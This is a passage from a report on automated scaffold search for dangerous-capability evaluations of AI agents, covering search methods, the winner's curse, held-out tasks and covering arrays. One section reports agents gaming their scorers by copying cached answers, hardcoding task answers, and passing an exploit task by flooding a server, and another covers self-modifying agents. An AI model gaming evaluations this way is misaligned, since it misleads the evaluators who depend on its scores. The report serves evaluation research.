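On six benchmarks of questions, mathematics and short programs, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-made method. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2 in the same comparison, below the 72.8 that GPT-4o-mini scored when simply asked for the answer. A search can therefore return a design that is worse than no scaffold, although this result comes from the developers of a competing method. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025)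 reports a cost of about $44 for one 20-round AFlow search.

Both methods are now outdated. Their benchmarks consist mostly of questions a model can answer in a few calls, whereas a modern agent may take hundreds of steps.

### Evolving prompts

A search that changes only prompts has far less to explore. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with systems that have very simple prompts. One of these systems answers questions that need facts from several documents, and the prompt for its second search just names the inputs and asks for a query. The program runs the system on a small batch of tasks. A model then reads the full record of each run and the scorer's comments, and rewrites one prompt. After several rounds, the prompt for the second search included a warning that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, and an instruction to write a query for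 the missing ones.

GEPA scores a new prompt in two stages. It first tests the prompt on the same small batch of tasks as before, and it runs the much larger set used to choose between candidates only if the score improves. Even with this filter, GEPA used most of its runs to choose between candidates rather than to learn how to improve them.

To choose which prompt to revise, the program keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one task, except those that another candidate matches or beats on every task. It then picks one at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it is the only one that solves a difficult task. On four benchmarks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always revised the prompt with the best average. In the latter case, the search found one good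 idea early and used the rest of its budget trying to refine it.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score by 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and by 12.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Each search with Qwen took between 1,839 and 7,051 runs. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make successful attempts more likely. The training took 24,000 runs per benchmark and raised the average score by 3.7 points, though it did better than GEPA on one set of competition mathematics problems. Unlike training, a search like GEPA's needs only black-box access to the model.

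### Agents that rewrite their own code

The agent under test can also be the designer. The idea comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version existed before capable language-model agents. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead of proofs. A coding agent edits its own code, and the program tries the new agent on programming tasks and keeps an archive of earlier agents as possible parents for new ones. The agent can't change how the program manages the archive or selects parents. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, lets the agent edit the improvement procedure too.

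This method assumes that an agent that programs well is also good at improving agents, which may not be true. An agent could score slightly higher on programming tasks through a change that leaves its descendants no room to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses this problem by taking an agent's whole line of descendants into account. Evaluators face a further problem when the dangerous task has nothing to do with programming, because success at it is weak evidence that the agent can rewrite its own code well. Using a separate designer avoids this problem.

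The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Part of the search therefore happens during each run and uses that run's token budget. An evaluator has to treat the whole self-modifying system as one configuration, because its scaffold may change during a run.

### Searching over whole scaffolds in 2026

*HARBOR* (2026) stays close to the table of factors and levels. Engineers list optional features, such as compressing what the agent reads or making it reflect on failures, and the program selects which to switch on, so it can't discover features outside the list. Ten such switches give 1,024 combinations. HARBOR uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses its predictions for untried combinations to choose what to test next. The search needs some scored combinations to start from, and these could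 come from a covering array, a short list of combinations that includes every pair of settings.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) puts no such limit on the search. Its designer, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, can rewrite the whole scaffold. The program saves the code, scores and full logs of every earlier design as files. There is no rule for choosing a parent. The designer searches the files with standard commands and chooses which to read, and in the most demanding search it opened a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents improved.

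In a text-classification test of how much the logs matter, the median design scored 34.6% when the designer saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries of the logs raised the median only to 34.9%, but access to the full logs raised it to 50.0%. Unlike a score, a log can show why a design failed, for example because the scaffold discarded a file name 40 steps earlier.

On TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 hard command-line tasks, the search started from two strong public scaffolds. With Opus 4.6, the scaffold it found scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the better starting scaffold and 58.0% for Claude Code. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 33.7% for the better starting scaffold and 27.5% for Claude Code. The gains over the starting point are small, and the search used the same 89 tasks for both tuning and final scoring.

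*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the best results so far. Its method combines a tree like AFlow's with a designer that can rewrite the whole scaffold. It chooses the next design to revise from the five with the highest scores. It favours higher scores 65% of the time. The other 35% of the time, it favours designs it has revised less often, weighting each by 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of direct revisions so far. Under this second rule, a design with no revisions is four times as likely to be chosen as one with three. The designer can also borrow from a library of ready-made parts, such as note-taking tools and checks on tool calls.

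Each search tried 15 new designs on about 100 tuning tasks, with five runs per task, then tested the winning design on about 200 other tasks. Every agent used GPT-5.4 mini.

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Codex | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench (customer service) | 64.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 81.8 |
| AppWorld (using everyday apps) | 72.0 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.8 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
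| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 72.4 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (short programs) | 28.3 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 32.5 |
| Average | 58.6 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

HarnessFlow's scaffolds came first on all six benchmarks and cost about $0.10 a task, while the hand-built scaffolds cost two to three times as much. The limit of 15 designs may partly explain HarnessFlow's lead over Meta-Harness, which normally tries about four times as many.

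Luck in the search may also have affected the result. When Hong and colleagues chose parents by score alone, the result on SWE-bench Verified fell from 75.4% to 68.8%, barely above the starting scaffold. Choosing only by how often a design had been revised gave 68.3%. Combining the two rules may explain the difference, but the search that combined them may also have found, by chance, a good idea that the others missed. The five repeats measure how much the finished scaffold's score varies, not how much the result would vary if the search were run again.

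The search raised the average score on the first three benchmarks in the table by 16.1 points with GPT-5.4 mini and by 9.4 with the full GPT-5.4, which had less room to improve. As a share of the points still available, the gains were similar, at about 42% and 36%. With GPT-5.4, the hand-built scaffold Codex scored about 2 points higher on WebShop than the design found by the search. Evaluators should therefore test good existing scaffolds alongside the search's designs rather than rely on the search alone.

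Scoring the starting scaffold and 15 new ones takes about 16 × 100 × 5 = 8,000 runs per benchmark. At HarnessFlow's price per task, these runs would cost about $800, plus the cost of the designer. At HAL's average price, they would cost nearly $15,000, about a fifth of the cost of testing all 81 configurations just as thoroughly.

### A better designer finds more

The result of a search depends on the designer as well as on the model under test. The *HarnessOpt-Bench* experiments gave five designers the same deliberately simple scaffolds to improve, with the same limit on scoring. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that each achieved,

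g = (s_new − s_start) / (1 − s_start).

On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about a fixed set of documents, the starting scaffold scored 34%. When both designers worked in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5 achieved a g of 0.63 (a score of about 76%) and GPT-5.6 Terra achieved 0.14 (about 43%). The same model answered the questions each time. An evaluator who had used only the weaker designer would have concluded that little improvement was possible.

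The more successful designers tried changes to more parts of the scaffold, such as its prompts, time limits, memory and tools. They also made more changes overall, so the benefit may have come from effort rather than variety. Designers that read more of the test output did not tend to make larger gains, which seems to conflict with the Meta-Harness experiment. But the designers in HarnessOpt-Bench could see which tasks had failed without opening the full logs, which they almost never did. The Meta-Harness result is better evidence about whether the logs help, because the researchers changed only what the designer could see.

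### Dropping weak designs early

Scoring designs takes most of the resources in a search, and much of that goes to designs that turn out to be poor. *Successive halving* reduces this waste by giving every design a short test, dropping the worst and testing the rest more thoroughly. The name comes from versions that drop half each time, but the fraction can vary. With the 81 configurations, the evaluator could keep the best third after each round and run each task once.

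| Round | Configurations | Tasks for each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 5 | 405 |
| 2 | 27 | 15 | 405 |
| 3 | 9 | 45 | 405 |
| Total | | | 1,215 |

Running all 81 configurations on 45 tasks would take 3,645 runs, three times as many as testing in rounds. At HAL's average price, testing in rounds saves about $4,500. Reusing results from earlier rounds would cut the total to 945 runs, since a configuration moving from 5 tasks to 15 would need only 10 new runs. However, the scores of configurations that advance would then still include any lucky results from the first round.

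The best configuration can do badly by chance on only five tasks. Suppose it solves 60% of tasks and each of the other 80 configurations solves 40%. The best one will solve two or fewer of its five tasks about 32% of the time. About 25 of the others will solve three or more, which fills nearly all of the 27 places, so the first cut removes the best configuration almost a third of the time. If it survives, the second cut, on 15 new tasks, removes it about one time in seven. The loss matters less if several configurations are nearly as good as the best, because one of them will probably get through.

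More tasks in the first round would reduce this kind of error, but not the error from early tasks that differ systematically from later ones. In Starace's study, planning helped Claude Opus 4.7 only on the harder GAIA questions. If the first five tasks are easy, planning scaffolds lose their advantage in the round that eliminates the most configurations. If the tasks are too hard, every configuration scores zero and the choice of survivors is arbitrary.

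Using small token budgets in the early rounds to save money is risky for the same reason. On AISI's simulated network attack, all the configurations would have tied in a first round at 10 million tokens. A slow, careful design can also look worse than a hasty one until both have enough tokens to finish.

An evaluator can guard against these errors by choosing early tasks of mixed difficulty that some configurations pass and others fail. Reserving a few places for each type of scaffold also helps, so that a poor first round doesn't eliminate every planner. If the results will support a claim that a model can't do something, it is worth also giving the full test to a few dropped configurations, because the cuts were too severe if one of them beats the finalists.

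### Estimating what an attacker could reach

Searches can also estimate Cap(m, k, t), the best score that someone with a given amount of money, skill and time could reach. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) did this for a small open-weight model, assuming an attacker with a fixed computing budget and no help from people or stronger models. Eight GPU-hours of rented computing, costing less than $36, raised the model's success rate on a set of practice security exercises by more than 40% relative to the starting agent.

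That figure is for the most effective of five kinds of improvement, one of which was a search similar to Meta Agent Search. In that search, the model under test designed its own workflows and found better ones. But the scores varied widely between rounds, probably because the model saw only a success rate for each earlier workflow. This fits the Meta-Harness finding that scores alone are poor guidance.

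Testing only the original agent would have missed an improvement that almost any attacker could afford. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors increase simple settings, such as the number of attempts, until the results stop improving, and show that the results have levelled off. An assessor could also repeat the search at several budgets and report how the score rises with spending, which would be more useful than a single figure for "the attacker".

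These estimates are lower bounds even for the budget they assume, since a better search might have found a stronger design for the same money. They also go out of date as designers improve, even if the model under test stays the same. Over five successive GPT releases, the share of possible improvement that the designer achieved on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model two years ago could use today's designers to build a scaffold that no evaluator could have found when the model was released.

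## How far can the best result of a search be trusted?

The best score in a search usually overstates how well the winning design performs, because the design won partly by luck. Evaluators can remove most of this inflation by retesting the winner on new tasks. Even then, the score may understate what the model can do, because the search may have stopped before finding a stronger design.

### How luck inflates the winning score

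Suppose nine configurations each truly solve 50% of tasks, and an evaluator scores each one on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the nine scores will average about 1.49 standard errors above the true value, so the winner should score about 60%, or 10 points too high. With 81 equally good configurations, the excess would be about 17 points.

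*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, explains that the largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

In practice the errors are correlated, because evaluators usually give every configuration the same tasks. An unusually easy set of 50 tasks raises all nine scores together, so it doesn't favor any one configuration. If half of the error variance is shared in this way, the part that differs between configurations has a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 7, and the expected inflation falls to about 7 points. The shared error can still move the winner's score by about 5 points in either direction, which matters to anyone who reads that score as an absolute level.

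Inflation also shrinks when the configurations really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that amounts to

inflation = k · e² / √(s² + e²),

where e is the error particular to each configuration, s is the spread of their true scores and k depends on how many there are (1.49 for nine). With e at 5 points and no true differences, the inflation is 7 points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, it is about 3, because the winner is then more likely to be a good configuration than a lucky one.

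Hu and Tang measured the effect in searches where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better. In runs with predictions registered in advance, searches that reused the same 16 test items ended with scores 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, the prompt search described earlier, when it chose between prompts using 16 items.

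| Task | Gain on the 16 items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

These results don't undermine GEPA's published gains, which were measured on separate test sets. Hu and Tang used tasks that need only short answers, and they expect the curse to be larger for agents, whose results vary more from run to run.

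The amount by which a search's best score is too high depends on how many designs the evaluator tried and on how few tasks, not on how dangerous the model is. The error is therefore an unreliable safety margin, even for an evaluator who wants an upper limit and might prefer a score that is too high. It also distorts rankings, because a longer search inflates a model's score more.

### Keeping some tasks back

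The remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and measure the winner on another. Luck on the tuning tasks doesn't carry over, so the winner's score in the example should drop from about 60% to its true 50%. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), a study of scaffold searches on five benchmarks, every selected scaffold scored lower on held-out tasks than on the tasks used to guide the search.

The held-out tasks give an unbiased score only if the evaluator chooses a configuration before seeing any results on them. If the evaluator runs all nine configurations on these tasks and reports the best score, the winner's curse inflates that score too. The same bias builds up more slowly if the evaluator resumes the search after a disappointing held-out score.

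The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a three-way split:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | trying things by hand and reading the output |
| Tuning | 70 to 80% of items | choosing prompts, settings and other parts of the configuration |
| Evaluation | 20 to 30% of items | the final measurement only |

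No item should appear in more than one set, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. The guidance describes tuning and reporting results on the same data as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

A footnote adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. An evaluator with thousands of items doesn't need to use 70% of them for tuning. Absolute size matters for the evaluation set too. With 1,000 tasks, a 20% evaluation set has 200, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for a score near 50%. Cybench has only 40 exercises, so an evaluation set of 20 to 30% has 8 to 12, and the standard error is between 14 and 18 points. Repeated runs reduce the error from chance within a run, but not the error from which exercises happen to be in the set.

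A small held-out set is much better than none. In Hu and Tang's searches with 16 items, the typical error in the reported gain was 15.5 points. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh items cut the error to 5.7 points, at a tenth of the search's cost. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

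When fresh tasks are scarce, evaluators can use them more than once if they do it systematically. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN, which starts after the search has produced a fixed shortlist. SIREN repeatedly divides a separate pool of tasks into two parts. It uses one part to decide how much weight each shortlisted design gets and the other to score the weighted result, then averages the scores over all the divisions. The average is a score for the whole procedure of choosing from that shortlist, not for a single winning design. This suits an evaluator who wants to know how well an attacker would do by running a similar selection, but it gives no information about designs outside the shortlist.

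### Why a flat curve doesn't mark the limit

Evaluators also need to decide when to stop searching. The *expected-best curve* can help by estimating the best score to expect after trying n designs. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for tuning the training settings of language models.

Sort the B observed scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B, and imagine drawing n of them at random, with repeats allowed. All n draws are at or below vᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ. The best draw is therefore exactly vᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ, and the expected best is

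E(n) = Σᵢ vᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ].

Suppose five designs scored 40, 44, 48, 52 and 60. For n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best score is 52.6. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this formula gives estimates that are too low on average. Their correction averages the best score over every possible group of n different designs.

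| Designs tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 48.8 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| Corrected formula | 48.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 60.0 |

Each extra design adds less than the one before, but the point where the curve levels off does not establish the model's limit, because the formula only averages scores that the evaluator already has. Extending the original version to 20 designs gives 59.9, and the estimate can never exceed 60, even if the next design would score 80. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about performance beyond the number of trials run.

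A curve that levels off over hundreds of real trials is better evidence, but only about that search. In the OfficeQA experiment described earlier, the weaker designer's curve could have been flat at 43% even though a stronger designer reached about 76%.

A rising curve can also be misleading, because noise alone can produce it. If the nine equally good configurations each have one noisy score, the corrected curve will climb from about 50% to about 60%. The evaluator should therefore score configurations precisely enough that noise can't account for the rise.

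The formula also assumes that the designs are independent random draws, but most scaffold searches build each design on earlier ones. An evaluator can instead run the whole search several times and treat each search's held-out result as one draw, though this takes several times as much compute.

The usual bootstrap intervals around the curve can be unreliable. In Tang and colleagues' simulation with 50 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true expected best of 20 trials only about 70% of the time. The bootstrap redraws from the observed scores, which don't include the true maximum. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that are valid for any distribution of scores.

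*Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) goes further and extrapolates past the trials run. It assumes that scores follow a particular pattern near the best settings. That may be reasonable for numerical settings such as a learning rate. But a designer that rewrites code can jump to a different kind of scaffold, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern.

The curve is more useful for comparing models fairly. Dodge and colleagues found that, on a sentiment-classification task, a simple statistical model performed better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but worse when each had more. Similarly, an AI model that scores higher than another after five designs each could score lower after fifty.

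### Do the designs work on other tasks and models?

A held-out score measures how well a design performs on tasks much like those used to tune it. Results so far are mixed on whether the design also helps on other kinds of tasks.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. The team divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing the best design and 34 for the final test. The search raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the final tasks by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points. Each of the 34 final tasks is worth about 3 points, so the test could have missed a small real gain.

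Other searches have produced designs that still help after a change of tasks or model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) and *AutoSaddler* (2026) each ran a finished design unchanged with a different model. Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness to design a way of finding worked examples for mathematics problems, then tested it on new problems with five models, four of which had not been used in the search.

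| Search | Moved to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 34 new command-line tasks, three models | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| *HarnessCompass* | new tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| *AutoSaddler* | GAIA2, with Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| Meta-Harness, in the same test | GAIA2, with Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
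| Lee and colleagues | 200 new mathematics problems, five models | 34.1 | 38.8 |

The gains that carry over to new tasks are modest. With Sonnet, the *HarnessCompass* design added 8 points on the tasks used in the search but only 3.4 on new ones. In the mathematics test, an ordinary keyword search for worked examples scored within 1.3 points of the discovered method. The comparison between AutoSaddler and Meta-Harness comes from AutoSaddler's own developers.

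Whether a search result carries over to new tasks seems to depend a good deal on how similar they are to the old ones. *Beyond Final Scores* reports a short search on three tasks about making computer systems faster. The resulting scaffold helped on other tasks of that kind, including with a new model, but did not clearly help on unrelated research tasks.

In 2024 experiments with Meta Agent Search, Hu and colleagues found that agents designed on one mathematics benchmark scored up to 69.5% on another, where the best hand-made agent scored 43.6%. But on general-knowledge questions, the same agents scored between 62% and 67%, about the same as the hand-made ones. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks should therefore search on security tasks rather than reuse a scaffold found by searching on other tasks.

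Wang and colleagues also compared scaffold search with retrying the original scaffold. They gave the original scaffold five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and accepted any attempt that passed the task's tests, which produced an average score of 82.0%. A scaffold search with the same number of attempts reached 79.0% when a success at any point in the search counted, and the scaffold it chose scored 69.7% on a single attempt. Without this comparison, an evaluator could credit the chosen scaffold with a gain that came from the extra attempts.

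The search did much better when it adapted the scaffold to one task at a time. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its own notes, tools and skills during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. Such a scaffold may be useless in the next game. That would be a flaw in a general-purpose design, but it would not matter to an attacker who has only one target and enough feedback to learn from.

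### When a search exploits the scoring

A search keeps whatever raises the score, including cheating. In one run reported in *Harmony Harness* (2026), the search scored 100% on every measure on 30 software-security tasks, compared with a combined score of 46.7% for the original scaffold, but the result was an artifact. The paper describes the milder form of this failure as writing the search tasks into the scaffold.

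Agents can also find the answers during a run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that found cached outputs from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, whereas the same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. The researchers noticed because the agents had passed a case that was impossible to pass without cheating. Other evaluators could deliberately include such a case to detect copying.

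Worked examples can also leak test answers. Lee and colleagues' mathematics method draws on a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems. If the collection included the test problems, the agent could look up the solutions. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates, checked that no held-out problem began with the same text as one in the collection, and read the closest matches by hand. An automatic text check alone could miss a reworded problem.

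Held-out tasks can expose a scaffold that has memorised answers to the tuning tasks, but not one that exploits a weak scorer, because the same scorer marks both sets. CAISI gives an example from CVE-Bench, where agents have to attack a server through a particular software flaw. GPT-4o was supposed to crash the server with a specially written request. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. A search could produce a scaffold that uses this trick and scores well on every similar task, including held-out ones.

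Some scorers can't distinguish real work from fabricated work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that a scorer in a benchmark on collecting trade records gave 0.987 to both the correct records and a fabricated set.

Several precautions make the best result of a search easier to trust. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models improve scaffolds, lets the designer read the tuning results but gives each run a fixed copy of the scaffold, a task description without answers and a fresh workspace. It also scans what agents retrieve from the web for known answer keys. Developers can also repair the benchmarks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating, through leaked code histories or web searches, and that its developers removed the leaked histories before testing.

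Because a scaffold is readable code, people can also inspect the winning design. Lee and colleagues tuned and scored their Terminal-Bench scaffold on the same 89 tasks. They inspected it and also ran an automated search for text specific to particular tasks. These checks would catch a copied answer more easily than general-sounding advice that happens to fit those 89 tasks.

Searching for higher scores doesn't always produce more cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive agents from one search on a kind of programming task that the search had not used. The original agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases and the latest in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. The results don't show which changes were responsible, and they come from a single line of agents.

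### What to publish about a search

Dodge and colleagues found that, of 50 language-technology papers from 2018, only 10% stated how many settings the researchers had tried and 8% gave the range they had searched. Without this information, readers can't judge how much luck contributed to the best score or how thoroughly the researchers searched for a better one.

Evaluators should report how many designs they tried, including discarded ones, and how many complete searches they ran. The International Network also asks for a record of why they chose the final settings. The cost, the starting scaffold and the name of the designer model help readers judge whether a particular attacker could have done the same or better.

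Evaluators should fix the stopping rule before the search begins, because an evaluator who stops at the first high score is likely to have stopped at a lucky one. They should report the held-out score with its standard error and put the tuning score beside it, so that readers can see how much of the apparent gain disappeared.

An evaluator can report most of this in a short statement. For example, it might report that it ran one search, which tested 16 designs on 100 tuning tasks with five runs each, cost $15,000, and stopped at a limit set in advance. It would add that the winning design scored 71% on the tuning tasks and 64% on 50 held-out tasks, with a standard error of 7 points. If the scaffold itself would help an attacker, the evaluator can withhold the code and still publish all these figures.

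## How does a covering array choose a small set of configurations?

A *covering array* is a list of configurations, fixed before testing starts, in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once, where t is the array's *strength*. This spreads the runs out, whereas a search concentrates them near the designs that have scored well so far and can leave many combinations of settings untried. In the four-factor example, a strength-2 array tests every scaffold with every tool set, every tool set with every token budget, and so on for each pair of factors, using only nine of the 81 configurations.

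A covering array, written CA(N; t, k, v), has N rows, k columns and v symbols. For an evaluator, these are N configurations, k factors and v levels of each factor. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, requires that in any t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations appears in at least one row. Each row contains only one combination from those t columns, so N must be at least vᵗ. With three levels, covering all pairs (t = 2) takes at least 3² = 9 rows.

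### Nine configurations that cover every pair

Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, prints a nine-row array for four factors with three levels. With the levels from the example filled in, it looks like this:

| | Scaffold | Tools | Token budget | Helper models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple loop | shell | small | none |
| 2 | planner with rater | shell, browser | medium | none |
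| 3 | vendor scaffold | shell, browser, domain tools | large | none |
| 4 | simple loop | shell, browser | large | second copy |
| 5 | planner with rater | shell, browser, domain tools | small | second copy |
| 6 | vendor scaffold | shell | medium | second copy |
| 7 | simple loop | shell, browser, domain tools | medium | different model |
| 8 | planner with rater | shell | large | different model |
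| 9 | vendor scaffold | shell, browser | small | different model |

The scaffold and token budget columns cover all nine combinations of their values. The simple loop appears with the small budget in row 1, the medium one in row 7 and the large one in row 4. The planner appears with the same budgets, in that order, in rows 5, 2 and 8, and the vendor scaffold in rows 9, 6 and 3. The other five pairs of columns also cover all nine of their combinations.

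Four factors with three levels each form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 54 combinations. Each row of the array contains six of them, one for each pair of factors. The array's nine rows cover all 54 because no combination appears twice.

The same nine rows cover only a third of the combinations of three factors. There are four ways to choose three factors and 27 combinations for each choice, or 108 in total. Each row contains four, so the array covers 36. For example, it never tests the planner with a browser and a large budget. If the agent needs all three to succeed, the evaluator will miss that it can.

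Covering every triple takes 27 rows. One way to build them is to number each factor's levels 0, 1 and 2, then list every combination of scaffold, tools and token budget. The level for helper models in each row is the remainder when the sum of the other three numbers is divided by 3. Covering every combination of all four factors takes 81 rows.

With 100 tasks and five repeats, each configuration takes 500 runs. The table compares the arrays with two other ways to choose nine configurations.

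| Method | Configurations | Pairs covered (of 54) | Triples covered (of 108) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 9 | 30 | 28 | 4,500 |
| Random choice, on average | 9 | about 36 | about 33 | 4,500 |
| Strength-2 array | 9 | 54 | 36 | 4,500 |
| Strength-3 array | 27 | 54 | 108 | 13,500 |
| Full grid | 81 | 54 | 108 | 40,500 |

At HAL's average price, the two arrays would cost about $8,000 and $25,000, compared with $75,000 for the full grid.

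Changing one factor at a time misses the 24 pairs in which both factors differ from the baseline, such as the planner with a browser. The strength-2 array includes that pair in row 2 and uses the same number of runs. But when a score changes in one-at-a-time testing, only one setting could have caused it. Neighbouring rows of the array differ in several settings, so the evaluator needs follow-up tests to find the cause.

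An *orthogonal array* is stricter than a covering array because every combination must appear equally often, not just at least once. The nine-row array also meets this condition, so each scaffold gets the same mix of tools, budgets and helpers, which makes the scaffolds' average scores easier to compare. With a fifth three-level factor, nine rows are too few. The number of rows in a strength-2 orthogonal array of three-level factors must be a multiple of nine, so it would need at least 18 rows, while a covering array would need only 11.

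### Why larger arrays stay short

Adding factors creates many more pairs, but it also makes each row cover more of them. A row always contains one of the vᵗ combinations for every group of t factors, however many groups there are. If an evaluator draws N rows at random, the expected number of combinations still missing is

M = C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k factors. Each new row removes the same fraction of the missing combinations on average, one ninth for pairs of three-level factors. If M is below 1, at least one list of N rows must have nothing missing, since otherwise the average would be 1 or more.

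M falls below 1 at 51 rows for ten three-level factors and at 91 rows for a hundred. The guarantee needs only 40 more rows for ten times as many factors because the number of rows grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations. Colbourn describes a sharper bound of the same kind. Careful construction needs far fewer rows than random choice, and the best array for ten three-level factors has 14.

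Colbourn also describes a way to combine small arrays that shows how slowly the number of rows grows as factors are added. Suppose there are 16 three-level factors, arranged in four groups of four. In the first nine rows, each group uses the four columns of the nine-row array, one for each of its members. This covers any two factors in different positions within their groups. In the next nine rows, all four factors in a group copy a single column, and each group copies a different one. This covers any two factors in different groups. Any two factors differ in position, group or both, so these 18 rows, out of 43 million possible configurations, cover every pair. Repeating the construction gives 27 rows for 64 factors.

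The minimum number of rows has been proved for some covering arrays. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists the minimums for covering all pairs of three-level factors: 11 rows for five factors, 12 for six or seven, 13 for eight or nine, and 14 for ten. For on/off factors, a formula gives the minimum, and *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a starting point. Six rows are enough for up to ten on/off factors, and eight rows for up to 35. HARBOR's ten optional features would therefore need only six rows to cover every pair.

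The first four sizes in this table are proven minimums. For most other cases, nobody knows the minimum, and published sizes are the smallest that a program has found. In *IPOG*, Lei, Kacker and colleagues generated the last five arrays with their tool FireEye.

| Factors | Strength | Full grid | Rows in the array | Runs at 500 per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with two levels | 2 | 1,024 | 6 | 3,000 |
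| 5 with three levels | 2 | 243 | 11 | 5,500 |
| 10 with three levels | 2 | 59,049 | 14 | 7,000 |
| 6 with three levels | 3 | 729 | 33 | 16,500 |
| 10 with three levels | 4 | 59,049 | 229 | 114,500 |
| 10 with five levels | 2 | 9,765,625 | 48 | 24,000 |
| 10 with five levels | 3 | 9,765,625 | 308 | 154,000 |
| 10 with five levels | 4 | 9,765,625 | 1,843 | 921,500 |
| 10 with five levels | 6 | 9,765,625 | 50,920 | 25,460,000 |

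The ten factors listed at the start of the report, with three levels each, fall in the third row. Covering every pair would cost about $13,000 at HAL's average price, compared with $54 million for the full grid.

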